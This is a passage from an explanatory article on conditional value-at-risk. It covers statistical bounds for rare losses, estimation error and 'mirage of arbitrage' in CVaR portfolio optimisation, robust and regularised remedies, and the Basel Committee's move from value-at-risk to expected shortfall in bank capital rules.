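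Brown's theorem assumes a continuous loss, though adding a negligible random amount to each outcome would make the example qualify. Thomas and Learned-Miller published an alternative in 2019 that allows discrete losses. They originally wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the largest possible loss. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, Thomas (2020) corrected this to say that the bound does not depend on the smallest possible loss. The original claim could not have been true. If a plan loses a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, 1,000 trials will show no loss 99.9% of the time, yet its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is 20,000. A larger loss could make CVaR arbitrarily large, and those trials would look the same.

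*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) builds on both bounds to study planning when the planner cannot fully observe the situation. But the bounds are far too wide for a rare catastrophe, because they have to cover every loss in the range. A catastrophe with probability 2.5% would make the empirical CVaR fluctuate by about 1,000 in samples of this size, whereas the one in the example makes it fluctuate by 63. Mansouri gives $M/\sqrt{n(1-\alpha)}$ as the best order of error that any estimator can guarantee across all losses between 0 and $M$. Improving on it requires a bound that adapts to the particular loss.

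*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) contains one. Its main term is roughly $\sqrt{M \times \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha/(n(1-\alpha))}$, so the width shrinks when the true CVaR is small compared with the maximum loss. The unknown CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, but for a clean record one can solve for it. At 95% confidence the four bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | CVaR after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials to certify 25 |
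|---|---|---|
| Zero-event | 600 | 24,000 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound* | 2,900 | 90,000 |
| Brown | 6,400 | 65 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 7,700 | 96 million |

The choice of bound can thus change the required number of trials by a factor of several thousand for the same plan and data.

More recent work extends the bounds to other conditions but still requires a limit on the loss. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) allows the samples to come from a substitute distribution, such as a simplified model, if one can limit its discrepancy from the true distribution. The limit on the discrepancy would have to be very tight here, because a simulator that understates the probability of the catastrophe by one in 8,000 understates CVaR by 25, the entire ceiling.

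If the loss has no maximum, an assumption about the tail has to take the place of $M$. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers light-tailed losses, whose extreme values become rare about as fast as those of a normal distribution. For heavier tails, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume a known limit $K$ on the mean of $X^{1+\lambda}$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their error bound has the form

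$$\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\,K^{1/(1+\lambda)}\left(\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $\lambda = 1$, as before, but only as $1/n^{1/3}$ when $\lambda = 0.5$. In the second case, a tenfold gain in precision takes 1,000 times as many trials, rather than 100 times as many. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

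Knowing $K$ already means knowing a good deal about the catastrophe. In the example the mean squared loss is 10,000, and someone who knew only that it was no higher than this could conclude that CVaR is at most 447 before running a single trial. A clean record has a mean squared loss of zero, so the planner cannot estimate $K$ from the data, just as they cannot estimate $M$. Checking the results repeatedly as they come in does not remove the need for a known limit. Anytime-valid bounds for CVaR remain correct however often the tester looks and whenever they stop, but *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) notes that an existing version also relies on a limit of this kind. Each of these guarantees applies to a plan fixed in advance, and choosing the best of many plans on the same trials requires a wider margin.

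## Stock portfolios chosen under a tail-loss ceiling

Krokhmal and colleagues tried their method on the stocks of the S&P 100, an index of about a hundred large American companies. The investor divides money among the stocks to maximise expected return, while linear inequalities keep CVaR below the ceiling. Expected return and CVaR are both calculated directly from the scenarios, so the investor does not have to assume that returns follow a normal distribution or any other particular one.

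Repeating the calculation for a range of ceilings gives an efficient frontier, which is the highest expected return attainable at each level of CVaR. Suppose the frontier passes through one portfolio with a CVaR of 4% and an expected return of 0.5% a month, and another with a CVaR of 8% and an expected return of 0.8%. Putting half the money in each gives an expected return of 0.65% and, because CVaR is convex, a CVaR of at most 6%. The highest expected return attainable at a CVaR of 6% is therefore at least 0.65%. As the ceiling rises, each extra percentage point of CVaR adds no more expected return than the one before.

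Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, point out that early studies with real market data found very similar frontiers for CVaR and variance. They infer that the returns in those data were roughly normal, so CVaR was unnecessary.

A second ceiling is most useful when an investment's losses lie deep in the tail. Take 100 equally likely months and two funds. Fund A holds a broad mix of shares, while fund B earns more on average but collapses in a crisis. Their losses in A's five worst months are:

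| Fund | Worst month | Next four months | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 8%, 7%, 6%, 5% | 7% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 0% in each | 6% | 30% |

B gains in all other months. A ceiling of 7% at $\alpha = 0.95$ admits both funds, so the investor puts everything in B. A second ceiling of 15% at $\alpha = 0.99$ prevents this. With a share $w$ in B, the loss in the worst month is $9(1-w) + 30w$, so the second ceiling limits $w$ to 29%. At that share, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is 6.7%, so the first ceiling does not bind.

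However, the second ceiling depends on a single month. If the sample had started a little later and excluded that month, B would have shown no losses and passed any ceiling.

### Choosing from 50 months of data

Even 100 months is more than many investors would use. Lim and colleagues say risk managers rarely use data more than five years old, because the distribution of returns changes. Daily data are only a limited help. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, note that 250 trading days leave only 12.5 observations in the worst 5%, and that returns may not be stationary even over one year.

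One test used a simulated market of ten stocks with normally distributed returns, where the true CVaR of any portfolio is easy to calculate. The investor saw 250 days of returns and minimised the empirical CVaR for a range of target returns. Over many repetitions, portfolios with the same true expected return of 0.1% a day had true CVaRs ranging from 1.3% to 4%.

The earlier study by Lim and colleagues also varied the tail of the return distribution. They fitted a model to 299 monthly returns on five American stock indices between 1984 and 2009 and then simulated three markets. In the first, returns were normal. In the other two, each month had a 5% chance of a shock that hit all five indices together, with losses drawn from an exponential distribution in one market and from a heavier-tailed power-law distribution in the other. The investor saw 50, 200 or 400 months of returns and could sell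 short without limit, that is, bet against an index by selling borrowed holdings of it. Lim and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times.

The figures below come from the version in which the investor knows the true expected returns, requires at least 0.4% a month, and minimises either empirical CVaR at $\alpha = 0.99$ or sample variance. Minimising CVaR for a required return traces the same frontier as maximising return under a CVaR ceiling. "Perceived" CVaR is the empirical CVaR of the chosen portfolio, the only CVaR the investor sees.

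| Market | Months | True CVaR, minimising CVaR | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR, minimising variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 6.2–9.4% | 1.7–5.9% | 6.1–6.9% |
| | 200 | 6.2–9.1% | 4.3–7.0% | 6.1–6.2% |
| | 400 | 6.1–7.1% | 4.8–6.9% | 6.1–6.2% |
| Exponential shocks | 50 | 27.4–106.1% | 10.5–49.6% | 27.2–29.9% |
| | 200 | 27.4–44.2% | 17.6–50.0% | 27.2–27.7% |
| | 400 | 27.3–33.9% | 19.0–39.4% | 27.2–27.5% |
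| Power-law shocks | 50 | 11.2–17.8% | 4.7–9.2% | 11.1–12.4% |
| | 200 | 11.1–15.2% | 6.9–11.6% | 11.1–12.9% |
| | 400 | 11.1–13.0% | 8.5–12.9% | 11.1–11.8% |

The results were worst for exponential shocks with 50 months of data. True CVaR ranged from 2,736 to 10,610 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while perceived CVaR ranged from 1,053 to 4,957. Losses can exceed 100% because of the short sales. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the tail of a 50-month sample is half a month, so the investor was minimising only the largest observed loss.

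The market with the heavier power-law tail gave the milder results, possibly because of how the formulas define the two shocks. An exponential shock takes the same random amount off every index, plus a small fixed amount that is about one percentage point larger for the Nasdaq than for the others. Shorting the Nasdaq and buying another index therefore gains only about one point per shock for each unit of the position, so hedging a 20-point loss would take positions of 20 times the investor's money. Such positions are very risky in ordinary months, though a short sample may not show it. In the power-law market, the whole shock is proportional to a fixed amount for each index, and that amount is about 50% larger for the Nasdaq, so a short position of about twice the investor's money cancels most of the shock.

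Some samples contained no shock. The chance of 50 months without one is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, so about four such samples would be expected in the 50 repetitions. When Lim and colleagues dropped the required return and only minimised risk in the exponential market, the lowest perceived CVaR was 1.9%, which is typical of the normal market, although every chosen portfolio had a true CVaR of at least 22%.

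That simpler problem also produced a result in favour of CVaR. With power-law shocks, the true CVaR of portfolios that minimised empirical CVaR spanned 17.2 percentage points with 50 months of data, 4.0 with 200 and 1.9 with 400. For portfolios that minimised variance, it spanned 11.6, 7.9 and 6.0 points. Minimising CVaR was less reliable with 50 months of data, but it improved much faster and was more reliable by 200 months.

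A likely reason is that variance depends on squared returns. In this market the shocks have a finite variance but their squares do not, so one enormous loss can dominate the sample variance even after hundreds of months. CVaR averages the losses themselves, and that average stabilises with less data. Lim and colleagues give this advantage little weight because investors rarely have 200 months of relevant data, and at 50 months minimising variance was more reliable in all three markets.

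Knowing the true expected returns also made the investor's task easier than it is in practice. When the investor estimated them from 50 months of returns in the normal market, the true CVaR of portfolios with a target return of 0.4% ranged from 4.9% to 21.5%. Using variance as the risk measure gave almost the same range, so in this case errors in expected return mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

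### Why the chosen portfolio looks too safe

Most of the gap between estimated and true CVaR arises because investors choose portfolios by their estimates. Suppose 100 portfolios all have a true CVaR of 10%, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the lowest of the 100 averages about 5%. An investor who minimises estimated CVaR buys the portfolio with that lowest estimate, although its true CVaR is 10% like the others.

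A ceiling is vulnerable to the same effect. If the ceiling is 8%, none of the portfolios should pass. Each has a 16% chance of passing by luck, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten passes. The investor then buys whichever of the portfolios that pass has the highest expected return.

Real portfolios have overlapping holdings, so their errors are correlated, which weakens the effect. On the other hand, the investor can choose from a continuous range of weights rather than a short list. Write $C(w)$ for the true CVaR of the portfolio with weights $w$, $\widehat{C}(w)$ for its empirical CVaR, and $\hat{w}$ for the portfolio that minimises $\widehat{C}$ in a given sample. Then, whatever the correlations,

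$$E\Big[\min_w \widehat{C}(w)\Big] \;\le\; \min_w E\big[\widehat{C}(w)\big] \;\le\; \min_w C(w) \;\le\; E\big[C(\hat{w})\big].$$

The first inequality holds because choosing a new portfolio for each sample gives a lower average estimate than using one portfolio for all of them. The second holds because empirical CVaR is, if anything, slightly too low on average even for a fixed portfolio. The third holds because no portfolio can have a lower true CVaR than the best one. On average, the perceived CVaR is therefore below the lowest achievable CVaR, while the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio is above it.

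Lim and colleagues separated the two sources of error by comparing optimised portfolios with randomly drawn ones in the normal market. The empirical CVaR was slightly too low for the random portfolios and generally much further below the true value for the optimised ones.

Any risk measure is subject to this selection effect, but CVaR is especially exposed because it uses so few observations. When only the worst two or three months count, an optimiser can make a portfolio look safe by choosing weights that happened to do well in those months.

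### Apparent arbitrage

With enough stocks and few enough observations, the problem has no solution. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) studies this in a deliberately simple market. The stocks' returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and variance, so the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each stock. The investor doesn't know this and minimises the empirical CVaR, with unlimited short sales and no required return.

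If one stock happens to beat another in every month of the sample, buying the first with the proceeds of shorting the second costs nothing and appears to make a profit every month. Doubling the position doubles the apparent profit. A real profit without cost or risk is an arbitrage, and Caccioli and colleagues call this illusory version a "mirage of arbitrage".

The position doesn't even have to gain every month. Let $\delta$ be any set of purchases and short sales that costs nothing overall, and suppose its empirical CVaR is $-g$, where $g$ is positive. This means that the position made money on average even in its worst months. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity then give

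$$\widehat{C}(w + k\delta) \;\le\; \widehat{C}(w) - kg$$

for any portfolio $w$ and any scale $k > 0$. The investor can make the empirical CVaR as low as they like by increasing $k$, so there is no minimum.

A CVaR ceiling does not protect an investor when some position has a negative CVaR in the sample. Since CVaR is at least as large as the mean loss, such a position also has a positive average return in the sample. Adding more of it raises the estimated return and lowers the estimated risk, so an investor who relies on these estimates can seek an unlimited return without reaching the ceiling. Two of the properties that make CVaR coherent allow this apparent gain to grow without limit. Variance cannot fail in this way because it is never negative. In the same market, minimising variance fails only when there are at least as many stocks as observations.

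When the tail contains no more than one observation, a combinatorial formula gives the probability of a mirage. With $d$ stocks and $n$ observations it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-2}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For ten stocks and 18 months of data, the probability that no solution exists is exactly one half. With 36 months it is about 0.1%. For larger portfolios, this probability falls more abruptly as months are added, and in the limit there is a sharp boundary. At $\alpha = 0.975$, the investor needs just over two observations per stock for a solution to exist. Lower confidence levels require more observations per stock, because the tail includes more ordinary months and a position can more easily show an average gain over the tail.

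Just inside the boundary, a solution exists but is almost useless. As the number of observations per stock falls towards the critical value, the chosen portfolio's true CVaR grows without limit while its empirical CVaR falls to zero.

Caccioli and colleagues also calculated how many observations would be enough, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random samples. The method is not rigorous in this setting, so they checked the results against simulations. In the table, the error is the percentage by which the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio exceeds the lowest possible CVaR.

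| Error | Observations per stock, $\alpha = 0.95$ | Observations per stock, $\alpha = 0.975$ | Same, fitting a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 72 | 13 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 | 7 |
| 25% | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For 100 stocks at $\alpha = 0.975$, limiting the error to 5% requires 7,200 observations, or nearly 29 years of daily returns. Simulations with a heavier-tailed Student distribution with three degrees of freedom required about 3.7 times as many, or more than a century of daily returns.

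The last column assumes that the investor knows the returns are normal and only has to estimate their parameters. Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) warn against being reassured by it in *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*. Real returns have heavier tails, and estimating their shape from rare observations is as hard as estimating CVaR directly.

Another way to reduce the data needed is to optimise at a lower confidence level than the one that matters. According to *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk*, Mausser and Romanko showed that this can improve results on new data when there are few scenarios, and that the best level to use approaches the target level as the number of scenarios grows. Caccioli and colleagues' calculations imply a similar reduction. In their market the best portfolio is the same at every confidence level, so an investor who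 cares about $\alpha = 0.975$ but optimises at $\alpha = 0.90$ needs 33 observations per stock instead of 72 for the same 5% error. They see little benefit in lowering the level, however, because 33 is still far too many for a large portfolio. The method is risky when the best portfolio depends on the level. At $\alpha = 0.80$, for example, the crisis-prone fund B from the earlier example has a CVaR of at most 1.5%, so it looks very safe.

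### Penalties on large positions

The apparent arbitrage relies on enormous positions, so an obvious remedy is to penalize them, for example by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights, $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, to the empirical CVaR. Scaling up an apparent arbitrage by a factor $k$ lowers the empirical CVaR in proportion to $k$, but the penalty eventually grows as $k^2$, so a minimum always exists. *Bias-variance trade-off in portfolio optimization under Expected Shortfall with $\ell_2$ regularization* (2016) confirms that this penalty removes the boundary. The penalty can also be interpreted as a trading cost, because if buying a stock pushes up its price in proportion to the amount bought, the extra cost grows as the square of the position.

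A second approach penalises the sum of absolute weights, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$. *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an $\ell_1$ constraint* (2021) analyses this penalty with the replica method. The penalty grows only in proportion to $k$, so it removes the illusory gain only if $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh it. A firm limit on the sum always works, because it caps $k$. When the weights add up to one, the sum of their absolute values is at least one, with equality exactly when there are no short positions. A ban on short sales is therefore the strictest limit of this kind. Caccioli and colleagues acknowledge that such a ban would remove the instability they describe, although the weights might still fluctuate a lot from sample to sample. Their results without constraints are therefore a poor guide to whether a solution exists for a fund that cannot sell short.

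A strong penalty on squared weights biases the portfolio towards equal holdings regardless of the data, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when all holdings are equal. Equal holdings are the right answer in Caccioli and colleagues' market, but they may not be in a real one. Kondor and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to cure the instability would also suppress most of the information in the observations. They suggest that the investor might then do better to rely on expert opinion.

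El Karoui and colleagues try to avoid this by penalising unreliable estimates rather than large weights. Their method, performance-based regularisation, keeps the empirical problem and adds two constraints. With $R$ for the portfolio's return, $X$ for its loss and $\eta$ for the threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, these are

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(R) \le U_1, \qquad \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big((X-\eta)_+\big) \le U_2.$$

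The left-hand sides are approximately the squared standard errors of the estimated mean return and the estimated CVaR. A portfolio whose low CVaR depends on a few very uneven tail losses fails the second constraint, even if its weights are modest. The limits $U_1$ and $U_2$ in effect restrict how likely each estimate is to be far from the truth. The authors suggest choosing these limits by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping those that do best on data held back from the optimisation.

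The constraints are quadratic. The problem can be written in a convex form that standard software can solve, although the second constraint appears to make it combinatorial because the set of months that count as tail losses changes with the portfolio. The convex form replaces the exact excesses with the usual inequalities, $u_i \ge L_i(w) - \eta$ and $u_i \ge 0$. The paper proves that this replacement does not change the solution, apart from one special case that it treats separately.

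They also propose a simpler method for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and Student distributions. CVaR for these distributions equals the mean loss plus a constant times the standard deviation, so among portfolios with the same expected return, the one with the lowest variance also has the lowest CVaR. The investor can therefore minimise variance instead, which is estimated from all 250 days rather than the worst 12 or 13. This helps explain why minimising variance did so well in Lim and colleagues' normal market.

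El Karoui and colleagues tested both methods on ten simulated assets with normal returns, heavier-tailed elliptical returns, and a mixture of normal returns and exponential losses. On average, both gave frontiers that were closer to the true one and varied less between samples than those from minimising empirical CVaR. Both still depend on the losses in the sample. If the sample does not include fund B's crash, the fund's estimated standard error is also small, so the second constraint does not exclude it.

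### Allowing for losses outside the sample

Distributionally robust optimisation requires the ceiling to hold for the worst distribution in a set, rather than for the observed distribution alone. The set can be a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the sample, which contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Some distributions in the ball include losses larger than any observed, unlike the reweightings in CVaR's dual form, which use only the observed losses.

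For a portfolio, the worst CVaR in the ball has a simple formula. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) derives it from earlier work by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn:

$$\max_{Q} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{Q}(w) \;=\; \widehat{C}(w) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}\,\lVert w\rVert_*,$$

where $Q$ ranges over the ball and $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is a measure of the size of the weights. The best use of a budget $\varepsilon$ for making CVaR worse is to spend it all on the tail. Since the tail has probability $1-\alpha$, its outcomes can move by $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$ on average. How much the loss then rises depends on the weights. If the analyst measures distances between returns in the ordinary Euclidean way, $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. If distance means the largest change in any single return, it is the sum of absolute weights.

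The robust ceiling is therefore an ordinary ceiling with a safety margin that depends on the portfolio. With a radius of 0.1 percentage points, $\alpha = 0.95$, a CVaR ceiling of 10% and Euclidean distance, a single-stock portfolio has $\lVert w\rVert_* = 1$, so its margin is two percentage points and its empirical CVaR must be at most 8%. A portfolio split equally among 100 stocks has $\lVert w\rVert_* = 0.1$, so its empirical CVaR can be as high as 9.8%.

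The formula also shows that the robust method penalises portfolio weights, with the radius setting the strength of the penalty. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, had found a similar equivalence for coherent risk measures in general, using a different set of worst cases. They also tested a version that explains stock returns through a smaller number of common factors. Its portfolios had a lower CVaR, required less trading and had a better ratio of return to risk than those chosen by minimising the empirical CVaR.

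A crash missing from the sample that has probability $p$ and shifts returns by a distance $M$ uses up $pM$ of the radius. A radius of 0.1 points therefore covers a one-in-1,000 chance of a 100-point fall in a single stock, or a one-in-100 chance of a ten-point fall. The radius limits the expected size of what the sample has left out, and that size cannot be estimated from a record without crashes.

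Analysts often choose the radius by testing portfolios on new data. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) tries radii from 0.0001 to 1 with samples of 10, 100 and 500 observations, and tests each portfolio on 1,000 further observations. At the smallest radius, the results are close to those of the ordinary empirical method. As the radius grows, performance improves, then declines as the portfolio becomes too conservative. Larger radii still make the results more reliable, so the best choice depends on whether the investor cares more about average performance or about avoiding disappointments.

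A ball allows for errors equally in every direction, although only some of them affect the investor's decision. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) therefore learns the shape of the set as well. In a simulated portfolio problem, this lowered the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio while the set still contained the true distribution with high probability. The main test uses normally distributed returns, so it does not show how a learned shape would perform in a rare crash. Outside portfolio choice, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Al Taha and Bitar, 2026) tests a related method on real wholesale electricity prices. Its forecasts had a lower CVaR of squared error on new data than those of existing methods.

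Choosing the radius by its results brings back the selection problem, because the candidate that does best in the test may only have been lucky. Long (2025) addresses this problem in *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios*. The method computes one portfolio for each radius on a grid, each satisfying the robust ceiling on the earlier data. It then estimates each candidate's CVaR on later data, giving more weight to periods that resemble the conditions in which the investor will hold the portfolio. To correct for having tried many candidates, it calculates upper confidence limits that hold for all of them at once. The investor takes the least conservative candidate whose upper limit is below the ceiling.

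If distant periods are only weakly dependent and certain other assumptions hold, the chosen portfolio satisfies the true ceiling with at least a stated probability. The method chooses no portfolio if too few of the later periods resemble current conditions. This protects against a shortage of relevant data, but not against data that look relevant and happen to contain no crash. The only allowance for a crash missing from the data is the margin $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*/(1-\alpha)$ from the first stage.

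## Bank capital rules that replaced value-at-risk

Investors decide how much to allow for crashes missing from their data, but regulators set this allowance for banks, which have a reason to allow too little because creditors and governments bear part of the loss when a bank fails. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, introduced capital requirements for trading losses in 1996. Banks could calculate the requirement with their own models, using ten-day VaR at the 99% level. The current standard uses expected shortfall, the regulators' name for CVaR, at the 97.5% level. Because a bank's capital limits the positions it can hold, the requirement acts as a CVaR ceiling on its trading.

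### From 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall

In the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses, partly because they had fitted their models to recent, calm markets. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second requirement, "stressed VaR", based on data from a period of market stress. The Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that this was not enough because both versions of VaR left out losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to take on those risks.

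Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against an event that has a 0.8% chance of happening in the next ten days and would cost the desk 1,000. The 99% VaR is 0, and expected shortfall at 97.5% is $0.008 \times 1{,}000/0.025 = 320$. If the desk sold ten times as much insurance, VaR would still be 0, but expected shortfall would rise to 3,200.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing value-at-risk (VaR) with conditional value-at-risk. In a second consultation paper with the same title (2013), the Committee chose a 97.5% confidence level. It expected this level to capture about as much risk as 99% VaR, with generally more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme observations.

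The first expectation is easy to check with the table, which gives both measures in standard deviations for a normal loss and two Student distributions. A Student distribution's tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. The last two columns give approximate standard errors, from large-sample formulas, for estimates based on 250 independent days.

| Loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall | Error of VaR | Error of expected shortfall |
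|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Student, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.61 | 2.73 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Student, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.62 | 2.91 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

For normal losses, the new expected shortfall measure nearly equals the old VaR measure, so switching between them would by itself hardly change the capital requirement. For Student t losses with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher. Expected shortfall is the more stable estimate, as claimed, when losses are normal, because it averages about the six worst of 250 days, while VaR depends on only the second or third worst. This advantage disappears at five degrees of freedom, and at three expected shortfall is clearly noisier than VaR. The change therefore adds the most capital when losses are heavy-tailed, which is also when the estimate is least reliable.

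### Calibration to the worst year on record

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to search a record going back at least to 2007 for the 12 months that would have been worst for its present portfolio, rather than rely on data from the past year. The bank must repeat the search at least once a quarter.

Many of the risk factors in a bank's model, meaning the prices and rates that determine the value of its positions, have no record that long. The bank therefore runs the search with a reduced set of factors that do, and scales up the result:

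$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{R,S} \times \max\!\left(1,\; \frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}}\right).$$

Here $R$ and $F$ stand for the reduced and full sets of factors, and $S$ and $C$ for the stress period and the current 12 months. If current expected shortfall is 100 with all factors and 80 with the reduced set, and the reduced set gives 240 in the stress period, the bank uses $240 \times 100/80 = 300$. Expected shortfall with the reduced set must be at least 75% of expected shortfall with the full set, on average over the preceding 12 weeks.

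The ratio assumes that stress would have magnified the omitted factors in the same proportion as the others. This is a poor assumption for a factor that has barely moved in the past year, such as the exchange rate of a currency pegged to the dollar. That factor adds almost nothing to the ratio, however far it would move if the peg broke.

Picking the worst year raises the estimate, which is a sensible correction because an investor who picks the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR lowers it. But this correction can only account for crises in the record. A crisis that hits a market once in 50 years on average has a 67% chance of not appearing in a 20-year record. The chosen year is also a small sample, with about 250 overlapping ten-day periods. The worst 2.5% is about six periods, which could all fall within the same three weeks.

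Two other adjustments deal with behaviour that ordinary data do not show. The first accounts for the time needed to exit a position. The 1996 rules assumed that ten days was always enough, but banks could not sell in the crisis. The current rules assign each risk factor a horizon of 10 to 120 days, and banks extend the ten-day figure using a square-root-of-time formula. For a portfolio exposed only to the credit spreads of high-yield companies, which have a 60-day horizon, this multiplies expected shortfall by $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. That scaling is right for independent normal price changes but may be too small in a crisis, when one bad fortnight tends to follow another.

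The other adjustment limits how much diversification can reduce a bank's capital requirement. Banks had estimated correlations from pre-crisis data, and the diversification those correlations implied disappeared in the crisis. The rules now average the expected shortfall of the whole portfolio with the sum of the separate expected shortfalls for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If two of these classes have expected shortfalls of 60 and 50 separately and 80 together, the bank uses the average of 80 and 110, which is 95. The Committee thus allows the bank half of the reduction calculated with its model.

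### Risk factors with too few prices

A bank may include a risk factor in its expected shortfall model only if it can find enough real prices for it. A price counts as real if it comes from an actual transaction at arm's length or from a committed quote, which is one at which the provider must trade. The bank's own valuations do not count. The chapter on model requirements in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives two ways to pass, with at most one price counted per day:

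- at least 24 real prices in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four; or
- at least 100 real prices in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the rule required 24 prices with no gap longer than about a month. The Basel Committee relaxed this requirement in 2019 because some factors, such as farm commodity prices, come from markets that trade heavily for part of the year and hardly at all for the rest.

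The test measures how often people trade, not how much the data show about the tail. A pegged currency can trade every minute and pass easily, although none of those prices shows what happens when the peg breaks. A thinly traded bond might fail even if its price history includes two crises. The test does guard against mistaking a price that nobody has updated for one that has not moved.

The bank needs a separate stress scenario for each factor that fails. Each scenario must cover at least 20 days and be at least as severe as the 97.5% expected shortfall calibration. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. This loss is the quantity $M$ from the one-in-10,000 example, which the planner also had to find outside the data. A short position in a share has no maximum loss, because the share price can rise without limit.

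Under the 2016 version, banks generally had to add up the separate charges for factors with too few prices, so ten factors with a charge of 10 each led to a total charge of 100. The 2019 version allows for some diversification between them, which reduces the total to about 65 (or 32 for risks specific to individual issuers, if the bank can justify treating them as uncorrelated). In data from 37 banks, market risk made up 4.4% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, under the rules of 2009. The Basel Committee estimated that this share would rise to 7.2% under the 2016 version but only 5.3% under the 2019 one, partly because it assumed that the amendments would cut the charge for factors with too few prices by 60%.

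### Why default risk stayed on VaR

The Basel Committee was abandoning VaR elsewhere in its rules but kept it for the risk that a borrower defaults, the part concerned with the rarest events. This VaR is measured over one year at the 99.9% level. In 2013 the Committee considered expected shortfall at that level but thought that it "might be too unstable".

Measuring default risk with VaR can again miss large losses that are very unlikely. If a company has a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year, a desk whose only position would lose 100 million in that event has a one-year 99.9% VaR of 0. However, the rules require the model to reflect concentrations, so a supervisor has grounds to object.

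Some kinds of borrower have almost never defaulted, so missing data are a problem whatever the risk measure. The rules set a minimum default probability of 0.03% a year. By the zero-event bound, data alone can support a figure that low only after about 10,000 borrower-years without a default (500 borrowers for 20 years, for example). The Basel Committee also accepts that nobody can test a model directly against losses expected once in 1,000 years, so it instead requires stress tests and scenario analyses that go beyond historical events.

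### The argument from robustness

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo make the worry about instability precise in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (2010). They call an estimate of risk robust if a small change in the distribution the data are drawn from causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. A change counts as small here if it moves only a little probability, however far it moves it.

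If the five largest of 200 daily losses are 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the 99% VaR is 7 and the 97.5% expected shortfall is the mean of the five, 7.2. If the loss of 10 becomes 1,000, because of a typing error or a crash, VaR is still 7 but expected shortfall jumps to 205.2.

Cont and his co-authors show that no weighted average of VaR at different levels, including expected shortfall, can be both coherent and robust. Coherence requires that a worse outcome never get less weight than a milder one, while robustness requires that the most extreme outcomes get no weight. Weights that never fall as losses grow, yet end at zero, must be zero throughout. Leaving out the very largest losses and averaging the rest of the tail violates subadditivity. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that one such trimmed measure had been proposed as both robust and coherent, though earlier work had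 already found that it was not coherent.

Robustness matters more to a regulator than to an investor. Two banks with identical positions may disagree about whether to include a suspect price in the data, and in the example their capital requirements would then differ by a factor of 28. A bank that can defend either choice has an incentive to make the one that requires less capital. Banks have even more freedom in modeling the far tail, where there are no data to contradict their models. VaR at 99% leaves less room for this, and a rule that is hard to manipulate may protect depositors better than a superior measure that banks can manipulate easily.

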